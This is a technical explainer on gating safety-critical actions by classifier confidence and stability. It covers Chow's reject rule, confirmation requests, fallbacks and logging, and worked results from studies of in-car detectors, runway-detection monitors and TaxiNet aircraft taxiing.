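# Gating Safety-Critical Actions on How Stable a Classification Is: Confirmation Requests, Logging and Fallbacks

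## How a gate stands between a classification and an action

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of several labels. In a control system, a gate is a rule that determines whether the system acts on that label. If the label seems trustworthy enough, the system acts on it. Otherwise, the system may take another reading, ask a person, or switch to a simpler, more cautious behaviour. Researchers usually call this classification with a reject option, and the idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers worked on machines that read printed characters.

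In a car with a forward camera, a classifier might have to choose between "pedestrian", which makes the car brake, and "clear road", which lets it drive on. Without a gate, the program picks one of the two however poor the picture is. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes this as a drawback of ordinary learned models, which return an answer for every input, including those they are likely to get wrong.

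Most classifiers also output a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The simplest gate compares that score with a fixed threshold, t. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) defines this gate as accepting the label with the largest estimated probability unless that probability is below t. If t is 0.9, a "pedestrian" label at 0.97 passes and a "clear road" label at 0.83 fails. Raising t should reduce the errors among the labels that pass, but more labels fail.

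Some gates check the input before the classifier runs and reject anything too unlike the training data. Engineers can add such a filter to any existing classifier, but, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, the filter is built without information about where that classifier tends to make mistakes. Other gates use the classifier's output and can catch close calls between two labels, but their reliability depends on the score they use. Engineers can also train a model to give "no answer" as one of its outputs. This often performs better, but it leaves no separate gate to inspect or replace.

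### Confidence and stability

A stability score measures how consistently a label stays the same under small changes to the input, the model or the time of measurement. A program can compute one by comparing the labels from slightly rotated images, differently trained models or successive frames. Suppose a classifier labels one camera frame "pedestrian" with 0.97 confidence, the next "clear road" with 0.95, and the third "pedestrian" again. Each label would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, but the sequence is a poor basis for any action. A label can also be stable with low confidence, as when a distant figure in fog is labelled "pedestrian" for fifty frames but the confidence never rises above 0.6.

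*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) bases stability scores on the idea that a correct decision should not change under small perturbations. Instability is therefore evidence of error, but a stable label may still be wrong, because whatever misled the classifier can survive the perturbation too. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a program for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program would probably label a dog in a snowy field "bear", and the label would stay the same if the picture were turned five degrees or dimmed a little, because the snow would still be there. Several models trained on the same photographs might well agree on the wrong label.

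Confidence scores can miss one of the two sources of doubt that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish. The first is ambiguity, where the labels overlap and the available features cannot separate them; more training data does not always help. The second is novelty, where the input resembles nothing in the training data. Confidence usually drops in ambiguous cases but may stay high in novel ones. Khokhar and colleagues cite a result that a common family of neural networks gives high confidence almost everywhere far from its training data. Separate novelty detectors help, but they can also miss novel inputs. The National Academies explain that a network learns the features its training task required, and a new kind of object may differ in a feature the network never learned to represent.

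### What the system can do with a doubtful label

When a label fails the test, the system has four possible responses. One is to act on the label anyway, which is the right choice when every alternative is worse than the error it would avoid.

A gate can repeat the reading. The National Academies describe a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights, to get a better picture. Improving the picture matters more than repeating the reading, because repeated readings can share a cause of error. If two readings are each wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if they share a cause, such as a misleading snowy background, both can be wrong as much as 10% of the time.

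A gate can send a confirmation request, which is a question that a person answers before the system takes or continues an action. Hendrickx and colleagues say this saves labour, since the expert handles only the few hard cases and the classifier does the rest. The request also needs a default for what the system does if no answer comes in time.

Finally, it can switch to a fallback, a simpler subsystem or manoeuvre that does not depend on the doubtful label. The fallback depends on the machine. In Khokhar and colleagues' examples, an uncertain pedestrian detector would probably trigger emergency braking, and a railway component that keeps withholding its output would end up in a safe state where it stops. Aerospace systems cannot simply stop, so the designer has to find a way for them to keep operating despite the uncertainty.

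Logging accompanies all four. A useful record holds the input, the label, the scores, the threshold in force, the response, and any human answer with its time. Engineers need this record to reconstruct failures and improve the classifier. The National Academies want an "outer loop" in which developers collect novel cases and retrain on them. If the car stops because the label was doubtful, the record may not show whether the label was right. Someone has to review the images and decide, so that developers can tell useful stops from needless ones.

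### Counting right and wrong holds

Khokhar and colleagues measured several gates on a public dataset of network traffic, where the classifier had to separate attacks from normal operation. They left some kinds of attack out of the training data, and these unfamiliar records made up about a fifth of the test set. One classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees with a pooled output), was wrong on 12.3% of the records. The gate held a label if a second program flagged the input or if the forest's confidence fell below 0.8. Scaled to 1,000 records, the result comes to this:

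| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Held | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose labels the gate passes, here 77.7%. Residual error is the share of passed labels that are wrong, here 25 out of 777, or 3.2%. A false trigger is a hold, question or fallback that occurs when the label was right. The gate produced 125 false triggers, more than half of all the holds.

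Khokhar and colleagues report an error rate of 2.5%, which is the 25 errors divided by all 1,000 records. Dividing by only the records the gate let through gives a similar figure at this coverage, but the two measures differ much more when coverage is low. If a gate held 990 records and let through ten, five of them wrong, its error rate would be 0.5% by the paper's measure and 50% by the other.

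The gate held 223 records and caught 98 wrong labels. Holding the same number at random would have caught about 27, so the gate did much better than chance. The paper still calls the result far from optimal because of the false triggers. A gate's performance on one task is a weak guide to its performance on another. On a second dataset, of air and oil leaks in a metro system, the same design held 12.6% of the records, about 99% of those were wrongly labelled, and almost no errors got through.

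The network-traffic test also shows that a confidence score can contribute little. With the 0.8 threshold alone and no check on the input, the gate held about 0.1% of the records and the error rate stayed at 12.3%, because the forest's confidence was above 0.8 on nearly all its mistakes. With a logistic regression instead, the same threshold on the same data held 62% of the records and cut the error rate from 24.5% to 1.7%.

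When classification errors are rare, most of a gate's triggers can be false even if the gate is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 inputs and that a gate catches every wrong label while holding only 1% of the right ones. The gate will still produce about ten false triggers for each real catch, so most of the confirmation requests a driver or remote operator sees will be unnecessary.

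### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on how harmful errors and holds are. The standard answer comes from Chow (1957), who assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in his work on reading machines. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

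The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the label is right, W the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of declining to act. A right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, while declining costs R whatever the truth is. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

(1 − p) × W ≤ R, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − R/W.

If declining does almost no harm, the threshold approaches 1 and only near-certain labels pass. The threshold falls as declining becomes more harmful. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the gate never holds back a label once R exceeds half of W.

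*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-label case with R set to a fifth of W. For the car, that would mean "pedestrian" when its probability is above 0.8, "clear road" when it is below 0.2, and a hold in between. According to the paper, the rule does not need the exact probability. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 give the same result because both are above 0.8.

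Assigning the same loss W to every mistake is too crude for braking, because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than stopping for nothing. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a general form in which each kind of mistake has its own loss. The system calculates the expected loss of acting on each label, chooses the label with the lowest, which may not be the most likely one, and declines to act if even that loss exceeds R.

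The rule rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. If a component reports 0.99 confidence, the National Academies write, it must be right 99% of the time. The random forest above fell far short of this. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates from data, as they are in nearly every real system. They prefer to derive the threshold from the costs and the measured rates of true and false positives. Fitting a threshold to held-out data helps only while that data resembles the conditions of use. Distribution shift, a difference between those conditions and the ones in training and testing, can make the threshold unsuitable without visibly changing the scores.

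It also assumes that the losses from errors and rejections are known. Franc and colleagues observe that these losses may be in different physical units. In a car, for example, an error may cause injuries, while a rejection may cause minutes of delay. A designer who cannot put both on one scale can set the highest tolerable residual error and maximise coverage, or set the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise residual error. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of gate, which accepts a label when its expected loss is below some threshold. The designer still has to weigh the losses when choosing the tolerable error or coverage, but that choice may be easier to discuss.

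The last assumption is that the system can decline without causing harm, or at least at a fixed cost. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the literature typically treats the rejection cost as constant, though it may vary in reality. This assumption is the most likely to cause trouble for vehicles and robots.

### A worked example with invented costs

In this example with invented figures, a wrong action has a loss of 100 and the fallback, perhaps a gentle stop at the roadside, has a loss of 5. The confidence threshold for acting is therefore 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. At a calibrated confidence of 0.90, acting has an expected loss of 10, so the car should take the fallback. At 0.98, the expected loss is 2, so the car should act.

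If a person can answer a confirmation request, asking carries a loss of 1 for time and interruption. The person is wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong answer leads to a wrong action with a loss of 100, which adds an expected loss of 2. The total expected loss from asking is therefore 3, which is lower than the fallback's, so the threshold for acting without help rises to 0.97.

Suppose that 30% of the answers come late, and that each late answer adds a loss of 20 because the car is in a worse position by then. This raises the expected loss from asking by 6, to 9, so the fallback is now better. The change comes entirely from slower replies, since the person is equally accurate in both cases. Asking and the fallback have the same expected loss when 10% of the answers are late.

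The result can reverse again if the car stops waiting at a deadline and takes the fallback by default. An unanswered request then incurs a loss of 5 instead of the delay penalty. Asking has an expected loss of 3.9, made up of 1 for the request, 1.4 for human errors on the 70% of requests answered in time, and 1.5 for the fallback on the remaining 30%. This holds only if the fallback is still available at the deadline and its loss is still 5.

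### Declining has a deadline

A machine that sorts documents can usually meet that condition by putting an unreadable page in a tray for a clerk to check later, since the delay does no harm. A machine that moves cannot count on a delay being harmless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, finds that no response is universally safe. Even an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical interaction. The survey adds that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in effectively.

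At 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, the car needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the unidentified object is 100 metres ahead, that leaves 86 metres for new readings and questions, or just over six seconds at constant speed. Slowing down early gives the car more time. If it keeps its speed while it waits for an answer, it is doing what it would have done had it classified the road as clear. After 86 metres it can no longer stop short of the object, so the loss of 5 assigned to the fallback no longer applies.

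## An in-car design that measures stability, and tests of such scores

IEE, an electronics company in Luxembourg, has applied for a US patent on a gate that uses a stability score. Beise, Schroder and colleagues (2022), in *Method and System for Processing Neural Network Predictions*, describe a car in which sensors feed a neural network and a second program checks each output before the car acts on it. Their examples include a radar that detects a baby inside the car, a camera that detects a cyclist outside it and a monitor that detects whether the driver is under the influence of drugs. The design addresses adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that turn a right label into a wrong one. An attacker can construct such changes, but the inventors note that they can also occur by chance.

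### Two gradients and a threshold

A neural network turns an input x into an output f(x) using its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For a given input x₀, the design first computes the input gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each input value changes. It then reduces the list to one number, for instance the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares:

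M₁ = ‖∇ₓ f(x₀)‖

Suppose a radar delivers only two values and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4). M₁ is then 0.5, so a change of size 0.1 in the least favourable direction moves the output by about 0.05. If the output is the probability of "baby" and the label switches at 0.5, that change flips the label when the output is 0.52 but not when it is 0.90. M₁ is 0.5 in both cases because it measures sensitivity, not the distance to the switching point. Dividing that distance by M₁ would give a rough estimate of the smallest change that flips the label, which is 0.04 for the output of 0.52 and 0.8 for the output of 0.90. The application does not describe this step.

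The design's other measure uses the training objective J, the measure of error that training reduces. Its gradient with respect to the parameters shows how much a training step on this input would have changed the network:

M₂ = ‖∇_θ J(x₀, y₀)‖

The inventors reason that a large M₂ points to a region where the network had too little training data. They assume that adversarial perturbations also produce a large M₂.

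In use, the system does not have the true label, so it uses the network's own output as y₀. If y₀ is the raw output, say 0.90 for "baby", the output matches its target exactly, and with the usual objectives M₂ is zero for every input. M₂ is informative only if the program first rounds the output to a label, so that 0.90 becomes 1. The application does not state this explicitly.

In the simplest network, with one layer and two labels, both measures are close to an ordinary confidence score. If p is the probability of the label the network chooses and w is its weights, M₁ equals p(1 − p) × ‖w‖. With a rounded label and the usual objective, M₂ equals (1 − p) × ‖x₀‖. At a confidence of 0.97, p(1 − p) and 1 − p are both about 0.03, and at 0.60 they are 0.24 and 0.40. A confident label therefore gets a low M₁ whether it is right or wrong, and usually a low M₂ as well. In a deep network the gradients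 also depend on where the input lies, so they can add information beyond the confidence score, but only experiments can show how much.

The inventors also allow a weighted sum of M₁ and M₂. They give no weights, and the two numbers have different units, so a designer would have to fit the weights to data. Whichever score m the designer picks, it rises with instability, so the system takes its usual action if m is below the threshold and a remedial action otherwise.

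The extra computing is modest. Each gradient needs a backward pass through the network, which typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, and M₁ needs one backward pass for every output it covers. The program may also evaluate the score over two to ten neighbouring readings, preferably two or three, before or after the current one. Using later readings delays the score until they arrive.

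### Four remedies and no test

Beise and colleagues list four things the system can do with an unreliable output. It can save the output and wait for the next one to confirm or refute it. It can reject the output and stop any action that would follow from it. It can shut down the whole sensing system and issue a warning. Or it can ask the user to approve the label, for example through a touchscreen.

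These remedies are not equally safe for the baby detector. Waiting for one more radar reading delays an alarm only briefly, which should matter little in a parked car. Rejecting a doubtful "baby" label is much riskier, since it presumably stops the alarm. A doubtful "no baby" label should be rejected, because the system usually does nothing when it accepts one. Asking the user works while the driver is still in the seat, but a driver who has walked away will not see a question on the dashboard. Beise and colleagues do not match remedies to labels, set a time limit for the user's answer, or give a default for when none comes.

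The application reports no tests, dataset, error rate or threshold value, so it offers no evidence that either gradient separates correct labels from incorrect ones in a car. Patent applications do not have to include such results, but anyone who wants to rely on the design has to look for them elsewhere.

Another in-car proposal avoids part of the problem by gating a less dangerous action. *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, considers an automated car with a relaxed driving mode and a sport mode. A network estimates the passenger's stress from signals such as heart rate, and in some areas the car may use sport mode only if the passenger is calm and alert enough to take over. Before deployment, engineers calculate how far the network's output can move when its input changes by at most ε, and look for the largest ε at which the network still reaches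 a target accuracy. When the situation is uncertain, the car restricts itself to safe actions. The paper assumes that relaxed mode is fully autonomous, so a needless hold somewhat reduces the passenger's comfort.

### Counting how often the label survives

A gradient describes very small changes to an input. A more direct method makes n altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and counts:

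S = (number of copies that keep the label) / n

If 93 of 100 copies keep the label "pedestrian", the score is 0.93, but another 100 random copies would give a slightly different count. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 0.97. If the gate requires 0.95, this test cannot show whether the label meets the threshold. The interval includes 0.95 for any count from 91 to 99, and is entirely above it only at 100 and entirely below it only at 90 or fewer.

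More copies narrow the interval. If the share stays at 93%, about 500 copies bring the interval's upper end just under 0.95, and the gate can hold the label with some assurance. Run one after another at 10 milliseconds each, 500 copies take five seconds, and a car at 14 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time. Processing the copies in batches on suitable hardware is much faster. The program can also stop early when the result is already clear, since a label that changes in half of the first 20 copies will not reach a share of 0.95.

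The score also depends on how the designer alters the copies. A label may stay the same when noise is added but change when the picture darkens, so a score of 0.93 under noise and a score of 0.93 under dimming measure different things. Chow's rule requires the probability that the label is right, which neither score measures. To estimate that probability from a stability score, engineers have to take labelled data that they did not use for training, group it by score and measure how often the classifier is right in each group.

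### Disagreement between models and between frames

Instead of altering the input, a designer can train several models and compare their labels. With M models, the agreement score is

V = (number of models that choose the most common label) / M

and disagreement is 1 − V. The cost is M trainings in advance, then M runs for every input and enough memory to hold all the models. A small ensemble also gives a coarse score. Five models can only produce a majority of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so a threshold of 0.95 amounts to a demand for unanimity.

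Agreement over successive frames costs almost no computing, because the classifier has to label every frame anyway. Over the last K frames, the score is

A = (number of those frames that have the current label) / K

Waiting for ten frames at 20 frames per second takes half a second, during which the car above travels seven metres. Successive frames also share most of their content and lighting, even when the vehicle is moving, so the interval calculated for random copies does not apply to them.

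### Changed inputs and changed training data

Altered copies and frame agreement test whether a label stays the same when the input changes. Disagreement within an ensemble whose models learned from different samples of the data tests whether the label depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. M₂ in the IEE design is closer to this second kind of stability test, since it estimates how much the network would have changed if the new input had been among its training examples.

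Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, give a precise definition of stability to changed training data. They remove one training example, retrain and check whether the new answer for a given input is compatible with the old one. An answer may be a set of labels, and two answers are compatible if they share at least one label. A method has selection stability δ if, for every dataset of a given size and every input, at most a share δ of the possible removals leads to an incompatible answer:

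(1/n) × (number of removals i for which S and S₋ᵢ share no label) ≤ δ

Here n is the number of training examples, S is the original answer and S₋ᵢ is the answer after the removal of example i.

Ordinary classifiers do badly by this measure even when their probabilities hardly change. If a network gives "coat" 0.501 and "dress" 0.499, moving 0.002 from "coat" to "dress" reverses the label. Soloff and colleagues' method therefore returns both labels when a small change in the probabilities could put either one clearly ahead. They combine it with bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their probabilities.

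They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small grey images of clothes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. To measure stability, they retrained the classifier 500 times, leaving out one training example each time. With the ordinary network, at least one test image got a different label in all 500 retrainings. Averaging 1,000 models, each trained on half the data, raised the share of test images given a single, correct label from 87.9% to 89.3%, but the least stable image's label still changed in 96.6% of the retrainings. When they also allowed sets of labels, no test image received an incompatible answer in any retraining. The share given a single, correct label was 88.6%, and the average answer contained 1.018 labels.

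The paper also proves a guarantee that depends only on the number of examples, the number of labels and the settings. For these settings, and with averaging over all possible halves of the data instead of 1,000 of them, δ is about 0.006, so at most about 0.6% of single-example removals could produce an incompatible answer, whatever the input. The experiment took four hours on ten processors, which is manageable for small pictures of clothes but would be a heavy burden for a large driving network.

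A gate could hold the action when the classifier returns two labels. But the guarantee covers only consistency, so a classifier that treats snow as evidence of a bear could also satisfy it.

### Safety wrappers

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), at the University of Florence, tested whether several of these scores together can catch a classifier's errors. In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, they built a safety wrapper, a program that surrounds an existing classifier and either passes its label on or withholds it. The wrapper needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. It computes nine kinds of score, including confidence, agreement with other classifiers and distance from the training data. A random forest then uses them all to decide whether the label is probably wrong.

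The researchers applied eight classifiers to 33 public datasets, most of them tables of network traffic, hardware readings or sensor data. They used the results from 29 datasets to train the random forest and kept the other four for testing. On those four, the share of inputs that got through with a wrong label was always below 10%, while some of the classifiers on their own mislabeled up to 40% of inputs.

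In the best case, a logistic regression on one network-traffic dataset misclassified 22.63% of the records, and the wrapper withheld 22.64% of all records, including every misclassified one. The wrapper did much worse with a decision tree on another dataset. The tree misclassified 14.8% of the records, and the wrapper caught about half of those errors but also withheld correctly labelled records amounting to about 5% of the total. That left a coverage of roughly 88% and a residual error of about 8%.

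The researchers also measured how much each score contributed to the forest's decisions, out of a total of 1. Disagreement among decision trees trained on different subsets of the data contributed the most, at 0.289. The scores that compare the classifier's label with other classifiers, or compare several classifiers with each other, contributed 0.87 combined. The two scores that use only the classifier's own output probabilities contributed 0.06 combined. These are the highest probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

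The score most like the perturbation count ranked last, with a contribution of 0.004, and was among the slowest to compute. It counts how many of an input's 19 nearest neighbours receive the same label from the classifier. This result gives some reason for caution about gating on local stability. But the neighbours in this test are other data points, which may be far from the input, whereas designers can make perturbed copies as close as they like. A score can also receive little weight because another score already provides the same information.

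Khokhar and colleagues use the term fail-controlled classifier for a classifier that can be right, be wrong or give no output. A wrapper is one way to build one. They also describe a timer that rejects a label if the classifier took an unusually long or short time. The timer adds almost no computation but can catch only a few kinds of fault. To reduce the number of holds, they suggest passing a doubtful input to a series of alternative classifiers until one gives a label the gate can accept. In the worst case, the system runs all of them and still has no answer, after using time that a moving vehicle may need.

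In their image tests, they deliberately shifted the distribution by rotating 30% of the test images by 90 degrees, changing their colours or adding noise. They then compared gates that checked the input, the confidence or both. None of these gates used a stability score. On STL-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, an older network called AlexNet was wrong on 40.8% of the images. The gate that removed the most errors cut this to 13.9% of all images, but the share that got through with a correct label fell from 59.2% to 33.7%. The gate therefore passed about 476 of every 1,000 images, and 139 of those had the wrong label, a residual error of 29%.

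### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of gate on the task of finding the runway in a camera image during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a result as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

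An operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal approach, such as between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll. An input monitor measured the brightness, saturation, edges and visual complexity of each image and rejected extreme values. An internal-feature monitor rejected a detection if values from the detector's last layer fell outside the ranges the researchers recorded for correct detections. This last monitor comes closest to checking the network's own behaviour, but it does not perturb anything.

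The table scales the results to 1,000 images. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures by arithmetic.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught by rejecting as many at random | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 205 | 46 | 41 | 19.6% |
| Input | 191 | 41 | 39 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 106 | 40 | 21 | 18.1% |
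| All three | 408 | 97 | 82 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, and together the monitors catch nearly half of the errors. But they also reject 311 images per 1,000 on which the detector was right, and the authors consider the resulting availability insufficient for safety-critical use. The system rejects two fifths of its images in total, yet the detector is only slightly more reliable on the rest than on the full set. The checks on operating conditions and on the input did little better than random rejection, partly because both reject unusual circumstances whether or not the detector can handle them. The internal-feature monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

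### What happens under distribution shift

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the same images with excessive brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The internal-feature monitor lost its advantage where the detector made the most errors. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images. The monitor rejected 132 of them, including 47 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 108. The detector was wrong on 89% of the images the monitor accepted, compared with 82% of all images, so the system would have done better without the monitor.

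A likely explanation is that the monitor examines only the boxes that the detector draws, so it has nothing to reject when heavy noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is correct, a stability score could fail in the same way, because a detector that misses the runway in every noisy frame gives perfectly consistent results.

The simple input monitor worked much better here. It rejected every image with the strongest noise, the strongest brightness or one of the blurs. But it also produced many false triggers. In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on 707 of every 1,000 images, and the input monitor rejected 666 of those. Dario and colleagues regard this as acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare, though how rare depends on the airport. The input monitor could also miss a shift. With the other blur, which imitates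 frosted glass, at medium strength, the detector was wrong on 386 of every 1,000 images, and the monitor caught only 60 of those. They advise filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internal-feature monitor only on the rest.

The shift in these tests comes from the image, but a label can also be stable and wrong because of how the network has learned. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, added increasingly strong random noise to pictures of handwritten digits and recorded how long the network's label persisted. Some of the pictures were ordinary, and others contained small changes designed to produce a wrong label. In a comparison of three small networks, the wrong labels were very stable in the one with the strongest regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother, less sensitive models.

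This finding matters for the IEE design because developers have good reasons to make a network less sensitive to small changes, and doing so also lowers its input gradients. If the remaining errors are as stable as the correct labels, no threshold on M₁ or on a count of perturbed copies can separate the two.

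## Aircraft taxiing: read again, then abort

The landing tests count errors image by image, but a moving vehicle acts on a stream of images, and a wrong reading may do no harm if the next one corrects it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how a network's errors affect a taxiing aircraft over many steps, with and without a gate.

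The network is TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) describes, the camera is on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. The 2023 study is an early result from a coarse model and did not include a test on an aircraft. Later work has reused its error data, and researchers still use the taxiing problem to test new methods, as in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

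### A table in place of the camera

A direct analysis would have to cover every picture the camera could take. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They divided the safe range of positions, 8 metres either side of the centreline, into five bands, and the safe range of headings, 35 degrees either way, into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its outputs. TaxiNet classified the heading as "straight" in 4,748 of the 7,035 images where the aircraft was heading straight, so the table gives that output a probability of 0.675, compared with 0.304 for "left" and 0.021 for "right".

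TaxiNet classified position correctly for 62.4% of the images and heading correctly for 70.0%. More than 90% of its position errors were off by one band, and it almost never confused the left side of the centreline with the right.

The researchers combined the table with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the table, the controller chooses left, right or straight, and the aircraft moves by at most one band. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the 8-metre limit or turns more than 35 degrees, which would make it hard to manoeuvre. For an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, the table implies that the controller has only a 0.61 probability of keeping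 straight.

### What the gate changes

The gate checks neuron values inside the network, TaxiNet. A decision-tree program searched 5,554 other images for combinations of these values that occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new image matches one of the selected combinations, the check fails and the system takes another reading. It aborts after M failures in a row, with M set to 10 in the published model.

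Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the gate. TaxiNet still got the position band wrong for 34.2% of these and the heading wrong for 24.0%. About 1,140 of the 1,983 rejected images had a wrong heading, compared with about 600 if the gate had rejected the same number at random. The gain was smaller for position, with about 1,050 wrong bands compared with about 750 at random.

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting risks as curves. The percentages below are calculated from the transition probabilities in their published code, for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads straight.

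| Moves | Off the taxiway, no gate | Off the taxiway, with gate | Heading beyond 35°, no gate | Heading beyond 35°, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

A run ends at its first violation, so the two risks can be added together. After 29 moves, just under half of the runs without the gate have ended in a violation, compared with just over a quarter of those with it. Both figures are probably too high, because a single wrong turn in the model can shift the aircraft by a whole band. Moves in the model also have no duration, so these risks don't translate into a rate per minute or per flight. The comparison between the columns is more informative than the absolute figures. A modest gain in accuracy on each image cut the risk of a violation by about two fifths over 29 moves, and by more over shorter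 runs.

Nearly all of this benefit comes from skipping bad images, because the system almost never aborts. The probability of ten failed checks in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, at each position. Over 30 positions it is about one in a million, the same order of magnitude as the paper reports. If M were 3 instead of 10, the probability of aborting would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%, at each position and about 16% over 30 positions.

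These figures favor a large M, but the aircraft in the model does not move while the system repeats a reading, so extra readings carry no penalty. The model also ends at an abort and excludes any harm that follows.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying 0.179 by itself is valid only if each check fails independently of the last, which is unlikely for successive pictures from one camera. If dirt on the lens made the first check fail, the next two are nearly certain to fail too.

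As an invented example, suppose that low sun affects the camera 10% of the time, and that 95% of checks fail when it does and 9.3% fail when it doesn't. The overall failure rate is still 17.9%, but the probability of three failures in a row rises from 0.6% to 8.6%, and that of ten in a row from about 3 in 100 million to 6%. Anyone who estimated aborts from the overall rate alone would underestimate them by a factor of more than a million.

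The study's pass rates are a mild warning, since they range from 79% when the aircraft was heading straight to 95% when it was heading left, while the model uses 82.1% throughout. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume independent images from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research. They also calculated confidence intervals for the risks, though only for very short runs. These intervals account for the limited number of images, but the true risk can fall outside them if failures share a cause.

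Shared causes also affect the images that pass. The model draws each estimate separately, so a wrong "centre" at one step can make another more likely at the next only through the aircraft's position. But simulator studies of TaxiNet have found errors that persist. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that when the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing away from the middle, the camera captures less of the runway and the estimates go wrong. In one simulated run, these errors steered the aircraft off the runway. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), identified brightly lit runway markings as another cause. Rereading would not help there, because the markings stay bright from one picture to the next.

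The published rule also resets the failure count to zero whenever a check passes. If half of all checks failed, independently of one another, the system would abort at only about one position in 1,000. Counting failures over a longer period would reveal this problem much sooner.

### Remembering earlier readings

Another way to avoid the worst-case behaviour is to restrict what the controller may do. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) made the network return a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then allows a turn only if it is safe from every position in the set. With larger sets, the aircraft violated the limits less often but more often got stuck with no permitted action. The researchers suggest that a stuck aircraft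 could take another reading, stop or alert a human operator, but they did not study which to choose.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) used error rates from TaxiNet to test whether remembering earlier readings helps, in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. The 2023 table shows why it might. If all five bands are equally likely beforehand and TaxiNet reports "centre", there is only a 35% chance that the aircraft is in the centre band. If earlier readings had already put that chance at 80%, with 10% for each neighbouring band, the same report raises it to 87%.

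Each shield was tested in 200 simulations of 20 steps, and the comparison uses the settings with the fewest violations. With a shield that had no memory, 8.5% of runs ended in a violation and the other 91.5% got stuck, so none finished. With a shield that remembered earlier readings and allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, 25.5% of runs ended in a violation, 21.5% got stuck and 53% finished.

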